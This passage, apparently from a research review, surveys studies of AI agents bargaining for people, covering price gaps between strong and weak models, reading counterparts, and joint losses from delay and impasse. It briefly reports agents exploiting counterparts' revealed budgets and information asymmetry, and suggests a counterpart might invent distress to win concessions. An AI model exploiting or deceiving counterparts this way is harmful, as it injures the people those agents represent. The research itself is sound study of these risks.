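The same belongings went on sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different models got for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were statistically significant, and they are large relative to the prices: the median item sold for $12 and the average item for about $20. A weak agent cost its buyer about 12% of the average price, compared with 2% in the consumer-market study. One likely reason for the larger loss is that second-hand belongings have no list price to keep both agents close to the same figure.

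The price gap was much larger in some individual cases. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns, though, that its estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate how much Opus agents gained from haggling if those agents were also better at finding promising trades.

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

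People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. I wouldn't read this as evidence that they were equally well off, because a sample of 28 people is too small to reveal a modest preference. People's rankings also depend on which items their agents bought, and getting a book they like may matter more to them than overpaying for it by $2.

Tough instructions made little difference in Project Deal. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggression didn't pay significantly less, and sellers who asked for it weren't significantly more likely to sell. The model also mattered more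 than the instructions in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with books. The result for instructions in Project Deal is less certain than the result for models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for aggressive bargaining may own different things or care more about the money.

### Transfers and missing deals

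An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one Project Deal market, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35 in another. With Opus, the owner was $30 better off and the buyer was $30 worse off. Price gaps like this one are transfers, so the gaps in Project Deal and the consumer-market study don't measure joint loss, which has to be measured from the deals that didn't happen.

In Project Deal's mixed markets, people completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku. If all the missing deals would have benefited both sides, Haiku reduced the total gains in the market as well as its own users' gains. But some of those deals may have gone to people with Opus agents instead, in which case they were a loss only to the Haiku users.

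The total number of deals is more informative, and it doesn't clearly show a joint loss. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets. The all-Opus market whose deals participants carried out had 186, so the other three averaged about 199. Together, the two mixed markets had fewer deals than the two all-Opus markets only if the second all-Opus market had more than 205.

Even a full count of deals would be an imperfect measure of joint gain, because some deals destroy value. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, a completed deal that may well have reduced it.

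The consumer-market study's strong–weak comparison leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal, but its wider results show that getting good prices and making money are different skills. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall record on price across buying and selling, yet as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. In some of the negotiations it failed to close, the buyer could afford the full retail price or more, so a deal was possible. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but also lost many sales. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the highest total profits, about 13 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5, which closed plenty of deals but at very thin margins.

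Of these studies, only *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* directly measures the two sides' combined payoff, which rises with capability in that study. A strong agent's success is therefore not enough to show a joint loss. The strong agent may have found gains that a weaker one would have missed, and then kept most of them.

### When general ability is a poor guide

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better general reasoning leads models towards the same rational way of bargaining, using six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If general ability were all that mattered, one ranking of models would apply to every negotiation. In the main game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargains with a buyer who would pay up to 60, and neither knows the other's limit. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

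Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its counterparts as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest payoff as a seller but did clearly worse as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles and far worse than GPT-4.1, even though the two models have similar scores on general benchmarks.

Ríos and colleagues' results show that a model's general ability doesn't determine its bargaining style, and that a single score can hide a large difference between buying and selling. They also take the variety of styles as evidence against the idea that better reasoning produces rational bargaining, which goes a little too far. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both sides better off, and bargaining theory allows many stable outcomes in games like this, so two models could settle on different prices without either reasoning badly.

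Final prices also stayed close to opening offers. In 100 games between copies of the same model, the rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rise together.) Ríos and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, a bias in which the first number mentioned pulls later judgements towards it. If they are right, a seller could gain simply by opening higher, which doesn't take much reasoning.

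But the correlation probably overstates the effect. The researchers changed the two limits from game to game and expressed each price as a position between them, with 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's. Suppose every game opened at 50 and closed at 45, whatever the limits. With limits of 20 and 60, the opening position would be 0.75 and the closing position about 0.63. With limits of 40 and 80, they would be 0.25 and about 0.13. The positions rise and fall together even though neither price changes. This could have affected the results, because the models did favour round numbers such as 50 for their opening offers. A better test would assign the opening offers at random and measure how much the final price moved.

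In another of the study's games, one agent proposes how to divide a stock of resources and the other can refuse, in which case both may end up with nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got noticeably more than the other proposers, with an average payoff of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini. The study's results therefore fit the other studies' finding that strong models can take a lot from weak ones. They conflict only with the idea that general ability predicts which models will do so and in which role. Both can be true, since a trend across more than 30 models leaves room for many exceptions, and a pool of six can easily contain a few.

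Results also differ by company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a model's capability tier predicted whether it came near the theoretical benchmark, and its provider determined where near the benchmark it ended up.

Zhang and colleagues found that allowing models to reason at greater length didn't reliably lead to better bargains, so a principal with a weak agent can't count on longer reasoning to close the gap with a stronger one. Other kinds of help may work better. Zhu and colleagues found in *PieArena* that extra software support around the model helped some of the weaker models.

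Simple strategies can also beat sophisticated ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) cites a result from the long-running competitions for automated negotiators, which predate language models. A program called MiCRO, which neither learns nor tries to work out what its opponent wants, beat the strongest entrants. The competition's negotiations were simple enough that an agent could win without understanding its opponent. Extra ability can help an agent only when the negotiation is complex enough to make use of it.

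### Hard bargaining or easy concessions

A capability gap is a reasonable guide to which side will get better terms on average, but a much poorer guide to how much better they will be. In the consumer-market study, weak buyers got discounts 1 to 3 percentage points smaller than strong buyers did, while weak sellers gave away 5 to 11 points more than strong sellers did. We also can't infer from a gap whether the joint gain will fall, or whether the strong agent acted differently because its counterpart was weak.

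Many of the losses in that study came from plain mistakes, where an agent ignored its own instructions and its counterpart could benefit without being cunning. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget almost 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. As a seller, it agreed to prices below cost about 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

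Some cases look more like exploitation. Several models paid more than the retail price when they had a large budget. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on. Many buyers revealed it, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. The seller then made offers near that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. The seller clearly used what it had learned, but a seller that asks every buyer for a budget isn't singling out weak ones, since the weak buyers may just be the ones that answer.

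Buyers were also less careful when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom, because buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. This weakness came from the budget the principal had told the agent it could spend, so even a capable agent might show it.

In Project Deal, Opus may have done especially well against Haiku. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63, a difference of $5.55. But Anthropic estimates that a Haiku buyer pays only $2.45 more than an Opus buyer for the same item. The remaining $3.10 could be because Opus sellers were particularly hard on Haiku buyers, or because Haiku buyers bought more expensive things. Anthropic's analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't estimate a separate effect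 for each pairing of seller and buyer models.

The ruby sale suggests that a price gap can arise even when the stronger agent pays no attention to its counterpart's weakness. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices, set before any haggling, account for $20 of the $30 gap.

The best evidence on this question comes from GPT-3.5's record as a seller, which suggests that it gave large discounts to strong and weak buyers alike. In the 39 shared cases, DeepSeek-R1 got a discount of about 17% from GPT-3.5 but only 6% from a copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues also compared the discounts that all nine models got from GPT-3.5, and the best and worst were only 2.6 points apart. This suggests that at least three-quarters of the 11-point difference came from GPT-3.5 conceding to everyone,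 though the two comparisons use different sets of negotiations and may not match exactly.

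## Whether agents recognise weakness and act on it

A strong buyer could profit from GPT-3.5's large discounts without noticing that it was dealing with a weak seller. Deliberate exploitation demands more of an agent. It involves three steps:

1. *Reading the counterpart*: working out what the counterpart wants, how far it will concede and how badly it needs a deal.
2. *Choosing an offer*: making a demand that takes advantage of this.
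3. *Adjusting*: revising both the reading and the demand as replies come in.

Suppose a bicycle buyer mentions that she starts a job across town tomorrow. The seller correctly infers that she would pay close to her $100 limit, so he asks for $95 instead of his usual $75. When she says that a nearby shop has one for $80, he lowers his price before she leaves. Noticing her hurry would have gained him nothing if he had still asked for $75, and he would have lost the sale if he had stuck to $95 after hearing about the shop.

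A seller who asks everyone for $95 might at first do just as well as one who assesses the buyer. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each seller believed about the buyer and how his offers changed, as well as the final price. Two studies from May 2026 collected this kind of evidence.

### Counterparts with known weaknesses

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models against simulated counterparts that follow known rules. When a simulated counterpart makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

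next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise

The fraction λ is larger for a counterpart that is urgent or conciliatory and smaller for one that is aggressive. Suppose a simulated seller with a limit of $40 has just asked for $90. It will next ask for about $80 if λ is 0.2, or about $70 if λ is 0.4. A buyer who notices the larger concession can hold out for another.

The simulated counterparts come in six types, and the agents don't know which type they are facing:

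| Type | What mainly drives its prices | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its own hidden limit, urgency and stance | Its true stance |
| Taciturn | Its own hidden limit, urgency and stance | Little |
| Expressive | The agent's recent behaviour | Its true stance |
| Strategic | The agent's recent behaviour | Little |
| Stochastic | Noisy prices | Little |
| Adversarial | Hardball tactics | Pressure |

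The simulator first sets a price, then picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure). GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. An agent can learn something about its counterpart from the wording, but the wording never changes the price the counterpart has just chosen.

These counterparts are unusually safe to exploit because they walk out only after the first few rounds, and only if the agent's current offer is beyond their limit. All the models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible, but they might fall short of that against people or agents that resent a tough offer.

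### Better readers did not take more

In each round, the agent had to report its beliefs about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. Zhang and colleagues combined the errors into one figure:

belief error = (limit error + urgency error + stance error) ÷ 3

The agent gives a probability for each of the three stances. The stance error is a *Brier score*, which is based on the squared gaps between those probabilities and the truth, so a confident mistake raises the error much more than a hesitant one.

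An agent's belief error was a poor guide to how much it earned. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error (0.212) but took only 60% of the available surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest (0.271) and took 64%. GPT-4o-mini's error was slightly lower than Gemini's, at 0.251, but it took only 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 took the most, at 69%, with an error of 0.222. The beliefs an agent reports may not be the ones that determine its offers, but if they are, most of the difference between good and bad bargainers comes from something other than the accuracy of their beliefs.

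The agents also failed to learn during the talks. Every frontier model's belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, even though each reply revealed a little more about the counterpart. This was mainly because the agents misjudged the counterpart's stance.

All 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested took less surplus from counterparts whose wording revealed their stance (the candid and expressive types) than from those whose wording gave little away (the taciturn and strategic types). The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from about 50 cents to $3.80 of the $60 at stake in the bicycle sale. For nine of the models, the difference was large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance.

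This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if agents took advantage of naive counterparts. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to agents conceding too much to friendly counterparts and bargaining erratically under pressure. However, some counterparts that reveal their stance are aggressive, so revealing a stance doesn't always reveal a weakness. An agent could take more from the conciliatory counterparts but lose even more to the aggressive ones, and its average would still be lower. We would need separate results for each stance to rule this out.

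The effect also depends on whether the agent can see a reference price. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eleven of the models on Amazon products that had one, and the penalty for informative wording shrank for all eleven, by a median of 4 points. An agent that knows roughly what an item is worth is probably less swayed by a friendly message.

A second comparison gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An agent should gain from working out the hidden characteristics of the candid and taciturn types, because those characteristics drive their prices. But 10 of the 13 models took less from these types than from the expressive and strategic types. The differences were small, at most about 3 points, and no single model's result could be distinguished from chance. The types may also differ in how much even a perfect bargainer could get from them.

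### Inference, uncertainty and control

To find out why agents left money on the table, Zhang and colleagues gave them more information and measured how much it helped. In one version, the agent received the best estimate of the counterpart's characteristics that anyone could calculate from the talks so far. In another, it received the true values. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a near-optimal strategy to use as a benchmark. They then split the shortfall into three parts:

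- *inference* = surplus with the best estimate − surplus with no help
- *uncertainty* = surplus with the true values − surplus with the best estimate
- *control* = benchmark surplus − surplus with the true values

Suppose an agent averages $36 without help, $38 when given the best estimate of the true values, and $46 when given the true values themselves, while the benchmark strategy averages $50. Of the $14 shortfall, $2 is due to poor inference and $8 to facts the agent couldn't have worked out from the talks. The remaining $4 is due to control, meaning the agent didn't act well on what it knew.

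Zhang and colleagues report at least two of the three parts for each of the four models below. The parts add up to 100%, so any missing part can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |

(A negative inference figure means that the agent did worse with the best estimate than without it. A negative control figure means that an agent with the true values beat the benchmark, which is only an approximation to perfect play.)

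GPT-4o-mini bargained badly regardless of the information it had. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 gained little from a better estimate, but they closed the whole gap once they had the true values. A strong model may therefore fail to exploit a counterpart in a price negotiation because it lacks accurate information about the counterpart's limit. In the consumer-market study, many buyers gave this kind of information away by revealing their budgets when the seller asked.

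In additional tests, however, Zhang and colleagues found that exposing hidden information closed only a limited part of the gap for frontier models. The results for Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 therefore show that strong models can use a known weakness, but not that they always will.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows its counterpart's price limit can simply make an offer just inside it, but using the counterpart's preferences across several issues takes more planning. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a team at Salesforce had two copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate a car purchase over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, car model and warranty. The team drew each side's preferences at random, then gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's preferences. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

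The list came with advice to use whatever the counterpart badly needed as leverage, give nothing away for free, and offer just enough to get a deal. The informed agents therefore had both the means to exploit their advantage and an instruction to do so.

In the table, a score of 0 is the worst contract a side could sign and 1 is its ideal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | Impasses |
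|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 with Qwen, which is unlikely to be chance. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which might be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. An informed buyer hardly benefited either, gaining 0.016 with Qwen and losing 0.013 with DeepSeek-R1.

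Judging by the totals, information slightly increased the joint gain, but the scores appear to cover only completed deals. If we count impasses as zero, the total is about 0.87 with an informed seller and 0.95 when neither side had the list. This apparent joint loss comes from only nine extra impasses, though, and the impasse rate for uninformed pairs varied from 13% in this experiment to 5% in a later one. With DeepSeek-R1, an informed seller caused no extra impasses.

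The informed agents did pay attention to the list. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its reasoning text. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the counterpart's top five priorities and the direction the counterpart preferred. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers' beliefs were correct more than about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of insight, since those agents could repeat what was in their instructions. But agents without the list also beat chance, which suggests they learned something from the conversation.

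The trouble began when the agents had to choose an offer. The researchers measured two things each time an agent revised one:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the issues where the agent had considered what the counterpart wanted

own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

Here Δ is the change in the offer on an issue, d is the direction the agent thinks its counterpart prefers, and s is the direction the agent itself prefers. Both d and s are either +1 or −1. A seller who adds a luxury interior because the buyer wants one has made a concession. Raising the price is an own gain. An agent using its knowledge strategically would often do both at once.

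When the agents made a concession, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative. If only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers were especially generous, because they used what they knew about the buyer's wishes to satisfy them. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between sellers who gave way on the car model or interior and those who didn't. Price made up only 17% of the buyers' utility, so many buyers could probably have paid more and still been pleased with the deal.

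In 123 negotiations over sedans, the researchers found that the final price was much more closely associated with the first price anyone named than with how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues found a similar result for bargaining over price alone. In both studies the agents chose their own opening prices, so the link may not be causal. If it is, an agent can gain by opening aggressively with everyone, without learning anything about its counterpart.

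Agents were no better at adjusting to replies. In another experiment, the researchers made agents write down what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each trade made sense on its own, but the seller's undid the one the buyer had just proposed. Among pairs in which both sides had the list, impasses rose from 13% to 20% with the written plans, and the deals were no closer to Pareto efficient.

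The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should agree on mutually beneficial terms, which may account for some of the sellers' generosity. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may plan better. Because each agent faced a copy of itself, the experiment can't show how a strong model would treat a weak one.

The results still fit those from TERMS-Bench, because an agent needs only one good offer to exploit a known price limit but a series of linked trades to exploit a list of preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* also cites Deng and colleagues (2024), who found that language models exploited an information advantage when they bargained over price alone.

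### Information as a source of power

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this kind of advantage as a safety risk. In one of their 15 scenarios, *information asymmetry exploitation*, an agent knows its counterpart's constraints and uses them to set its opening offers and extract as much surplus as possible. The experimenter supplies those constraints, so the agent skips the hardest part of reading its counterpart and only has to choose an offer. In the bicycle sale, it could open at just under $100.

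To isolate the causes of this behaviour, Huang and colleagues kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals the same and varied features of the interaction, such as the incentives or who could communicate with whom. They repeated each condition and scored the results with a measure they had defined in advance. They argue that such exploitation comes from agents pursuing their own objectives within the rules, not from a fault in any one agent.

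If they are right, telling an agent to play fair may not achieve much. Across a group of scenarios that includes the information gap, Huang and colleagues found that warnings and fairness instructions were often insufficient when exploitation still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment prevented it. Their examples, however, are sellers who keep prices high together and agents that capture cheap computing time. Bargaining differs from both because the counterpart can refuse a deal. How well the finding applies to bargaining therefore depends partly on whether the weaker party knows when to refuse.

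### Regard for smaller models

An agent might also treat a weak counterpart worse because it gives less weight to that counterpart's interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests whether models act as though other models can be benefited or harmed. It defines *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider such benefits and harms for the other's own sake, regardless of how useful the other is.

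Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were tested in seven settings. Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard for other models, followed by Kimi K3. For example, Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subagent (a model working under its direction) that expressed distress. It was also the most likely to include protections, such as a tool for leaving the interaction, when it designed experiments on other models.

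Opus 4.8 showed more regard for recipients with higher parameter counts. A model's parameters are the numerical values it learns in training, and within one family of models, those with more parameters are usually more capable. If regard makes an agent less likely to exploit its advantage, Opus 4.8 might bargain harder against smaller models. This would be selective exploitation even if it had no estimate of how much they would concede.

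These examples differ greatly from haggling, and two other results suggest that the effect on prices could be small. Opus 4.8 showed more regard when it had to give up less to help. When price is the only issue, every dollar of generosity costs the agent's principal a dollar, so regard may have little influence. It might matter more in negotiations over several issues, where an agent can sometimes give a counterpart something valuable while giving up almost nothing.

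Opus 4.8 also showed more regard for models from its own family. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running an earlier version of Opus faced Haiku agents, which were smaller but from the same family. The effects of size and family would have worked against each other, so we can't tell from the parameter result whether to expect Opus to be harder or easier on Haiku. An agent in a real market often won't know its counterpart's size or family anyway.

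We also don't know whether concern for the recipient caused the behaviour that Cassel and colleagues observed, which they call only *apparent* regard. The full paper, also called *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), suggests that models may instead avoid text that resembles distress, follow human norms or extend their usual helpfulness to other models. The reasons models give for their actions may not be the real ones.

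Opus 4.8 gave more help to recipients that expressed more distress. Why it did so may matter less to the other side of a negotiation than the fact that it did. If the same happens in bargaining, a weak counterpart that describes its difficulties might get better terms, and so might a strong one that invents them.

### Selective or uniform play

The way agents' offers changed over time is the most direct evidence that they treat all counterparts alike. Zhang and colleagues grouped the models in TERMS-Bench into five bargaining styles: opening with a tough price and holding to it, opening tough and then conceding, taking a middle course, accepting readily, and mostly refusing. Behaviour varied much less between types of counterpart than between models, and no model changed style when the type of counterpart changed.

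That fits uniform play, but it doesn't rule out selective exploitation. Each type of simulated counterpart includes both urgent and patient ones, so an average for the type could hide harder bargaining against the urgent ones. The six types also differ in pricing and wording rather than general ability, so a model might keep the same style with all of them and still change it for a counterpart that made obvious mistakes.

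The evidence favours the view that agents bargain the same way with everyone and that weak counterparts do worse because they respond badly. Agents didn't take more from counterparts that revealed their stance, and their estimates didn't improve as the talks went on. When they had a list of the other side's priorities, they often used it to be more accommodating. An agent that can't reliably read its counterparts or exploit what it learns about them will struggle to single out the weak, but it can still do well against them by opening high with everyone. For example, if a seller opens at $95, a capable buyer might counter with $50 and settle near $70, while a weak one might accept $90.

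Measuring a pair effect in the social relations model requires comparing how an agent treats strong and weak models, and neither TERMS-Bench nor the Salesforce study did this. For now, the clearest way a strong agent can become more dangerous to a particular counterpart is by learning that counterpart's limit. A principal with a weak agent may therefore gain more by keeping the limit secret than by hiding which model the agent runs on.

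## How hard bargaining reduces the joint gain

A seller who knows the buyer's limit can take almost all of the joint gain without reducing it. If the bicycle seller learns that the buyer would pay up to $100, it can ask for $99 and refuse to go lower. The buyer is still a dollar better off by agreeing, so the sale goes ahead.

The total falls only if something else goes wrong. The talks may end in an impasse, or drag on until the deal is worth less. The parties may settle the price but miss worthwhile trades on other terms. They may also sign a deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal, which sometimes lowers the total too. Hard bargaining can cause any of these problems, but so can incompetence, and the two are easy to confuse in experiments.

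### A final offer to a buyer with a secret limit

Hard bargaining can end in impasse when just one piece of information is missing. Suppose a seller can make one final offer to sell an item that cost it nothing. The item's value to the buyer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and only the buyer knows it. The buyer accepts any price below that value.

At a price of p, the chance of a sale is (100 − p)/100, so

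seller's expected surplus = p × (100 − p)/100

The derivative, 1 − p/50, is zero at p = 50. At that price the seller makes a sale half the time and expects $25 per negotiation. The buyers who accept have values between $50 and $100, averaging $75, so they gain an average of $25 per sale, or $12.50 per negotiation counting failures as zero.

Every sale here is worth making, so the best possible joint gain is the buyer's average value of $50. The pair achieve only $37.50. The other $12.50, a quarter of the total, is lost because some buyers who value the item turn down the price.

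| Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $0 | $50.00 | $0 |
| $25 | 75% | $18.75 | $28.13 | $3.13 |
| $50 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| $75 | 25% | $18.75 | $3.13 | $28.13 |

Raising the price from $25 to $50 earns the seller an extra $6.25 and costs the buyer about $15.63. The difference of $9.38 is lost to both sides, but a seller that cares only about its own surplus will still raise the price. Above $50, further increases reduce the seller's surplus as well. A seller that asks for $75 earns no more than one that asks for $25, and it destroys nine times as much value.

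If the seller knew each buyer's value, it would charge just under that value and never lose a sale, so the joint loss would disappear. The seller would earn almost $50 on average, and the buyer would gain almost nothing. Keeping a limit secret therefore protects the weaker side but reduces the joint gain.

The calculation also assumes that the seller can stick to its price. Once a buyer has refused $50, the seller knows that the item is worth less than that to the buyer and has a reason to offer it again at $25. Buyers who expect a second offer may turn down the first even if they would otherwise have accepted it, and some of the joint loss then comes from delayed deals instead of failed ones. A principal can prevent this by setting a minimum price that its agent has no authority to change.

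### Losses that no procedure can avoid

The seller in that example could have avoided the joint loss by charging less. In many negotiations nobody can avoid it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure produces a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The conditions are:

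- One seller and one buyer each know their own value but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not be worthwhile.
- Each side tries to maximise its own expected gain and will misstate its value if that pays.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side can expect to lose by it, whatever its value.
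- No outsider puts in money.

"Procedure" here covers haggling, sealed bids, a mediator and anything else the parties might try. Under any of them, a buyer can pretend to want the item less than it does. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure has to leave an eager buyer and an eager seller each with a good part of the gain, and these rewards together come to more than the trade produces.

The theorem does not apply to the seller with no costs, because a sale was certain to be worthwhile. It also does not apply to a bicycle sale in which everyone knows that the seller would accept as little as $50 and the buyer would pay as much as $60, since a fixed price of $55 would always work.

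When the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, trading whenever the buyer's value is higher would produce an average joint gain of $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best achievable procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's, which yields $14.06, or 84% of the maximum. If the seller instead makes a final offer, its most profitable price is halfway between its own value and $100, and the joint gain falls to $12.50, or 75%. Of the 25% lost under the final offer, about 16 points would have been lost even under the best procedure. A joint loss between parties with secret limits therefore does not prove that either of them bargained too hard.

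The theorem would not apply to two agents that always told the truth, because they could compare limits and split the difference. But an honest agent would lose most of the gain to a dishonest one, so a principal has little reason to deploy an honest agent without some assurance that the other side's agent is honest too.

### Delay in a supply-chain experiment

Delay can reduce the joint gain even when every negotiation ends in a deal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, agreeing in round three instead of round one leaves 81% of the value (0.9 × 0.9), so the $60 from the bicycle shrinks to $48.60. A seller that uses the two extra rounds to push for better terms still earns more than it would have in round one if its share rises from 50% to more than about 62%.

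*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures this kind of loss in 9,840 negotiations by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that makes goods for $30 a unit bargains with a buyer that resells them at $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer expects to sell either about 80 units or about 40, and only the buyer knows which. Both agents know both discount factors, which the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.9.

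The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. Perfectly rational agents would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The headline results appear to come from the 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself:

| Models | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Share of best surplus before discounting | Share after discounting |
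|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Before discounting, the agents did very well, and the best models captured nearly all of the surplus. A third of the value was lost after discounting. The total shortfall ranged from 25% to 39% of the maximum surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were, and delay alone accounted for 21 to 34 percentage points.

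Stronger models took longer to bargain, and the delay wiped out their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting, but it needed 3.75 rounds and kept only 50.8% after discounting, the lowest share of the nine models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, captured the same 98.7% in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

These figures are better evidence of the agents' pace than of what delay would cost a real firm. At a discount factor of 0.4, one extra round destroys 60% of a side's payoff, yet two agents can exchange a round of messages in seconds. The study presents the discounted results as a stress test. If each round reduced the payoff by 1%, two extra rounds would reduce it by only about 2%.

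The agents also took less advantage of impatience than theory predicts for rational bargainers, and settled much closer to an even split. When the buyer was impatient (a discount factor of 0.4) and the seller was patient (0.9), the theoretical benchmark for the buyer's share of the surplus was about 13%, but the AI buyers got 40%. With a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the benchmark was 91%, and the AI buyers got 71%.

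A principal may still gain by telling its agent to be more patient than the principal is. The researchers varied the discount factor in one side's instructions while keeping the other side's at 0.9, then calculated what each principal would actually have earned. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most as sellers if their instructions said 0.9. But raising the seller's factor from 0.4 to 0.9, against a buyer at 0.9, also lengthened the average negotiation from 2.82 rounds to 3.39. The extra rounds reduce the value of the deal for both sides, even though the seller's principal alone chooses the seller's instructions.

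The results were mixed for buyers. At a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when their instructions made them *less* patient than their principals. The researchers didn't test what happens when both principals adjust their agents' patience at once.

### Poor terms and bad deals

The agents also lost 4.56% of the best surplus before any discounting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* divides this loss among three kinds of outcome:

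| Outcome | Negotiations | Surplus lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that neither side expected to lose money on, but with poor terms | 1,998 | 2.89 |
| No deal | 24 | 1.11 |
| Deal in which one side expected to lose money | 138 | 0.56 |

An impasse lost the most by far, because it wasted the whole surplus, but impasses were very rare. Most of the loss came from otherwise sensible deals for the wrong quantity, since the joint gain depended on the quantity and the payment only divided it. Under the study's profit formulas, an order of 80 units is best for a high-demand buyer and yields a joint gain of about $2,161, but an order of 60 yields only $1,795. For a low-demand buyer, 40 units yield $961 and 60 yield $595. Sellers that made the opening offer proposed 60.5 units on average, a compromise that suits neither kind of buyer.

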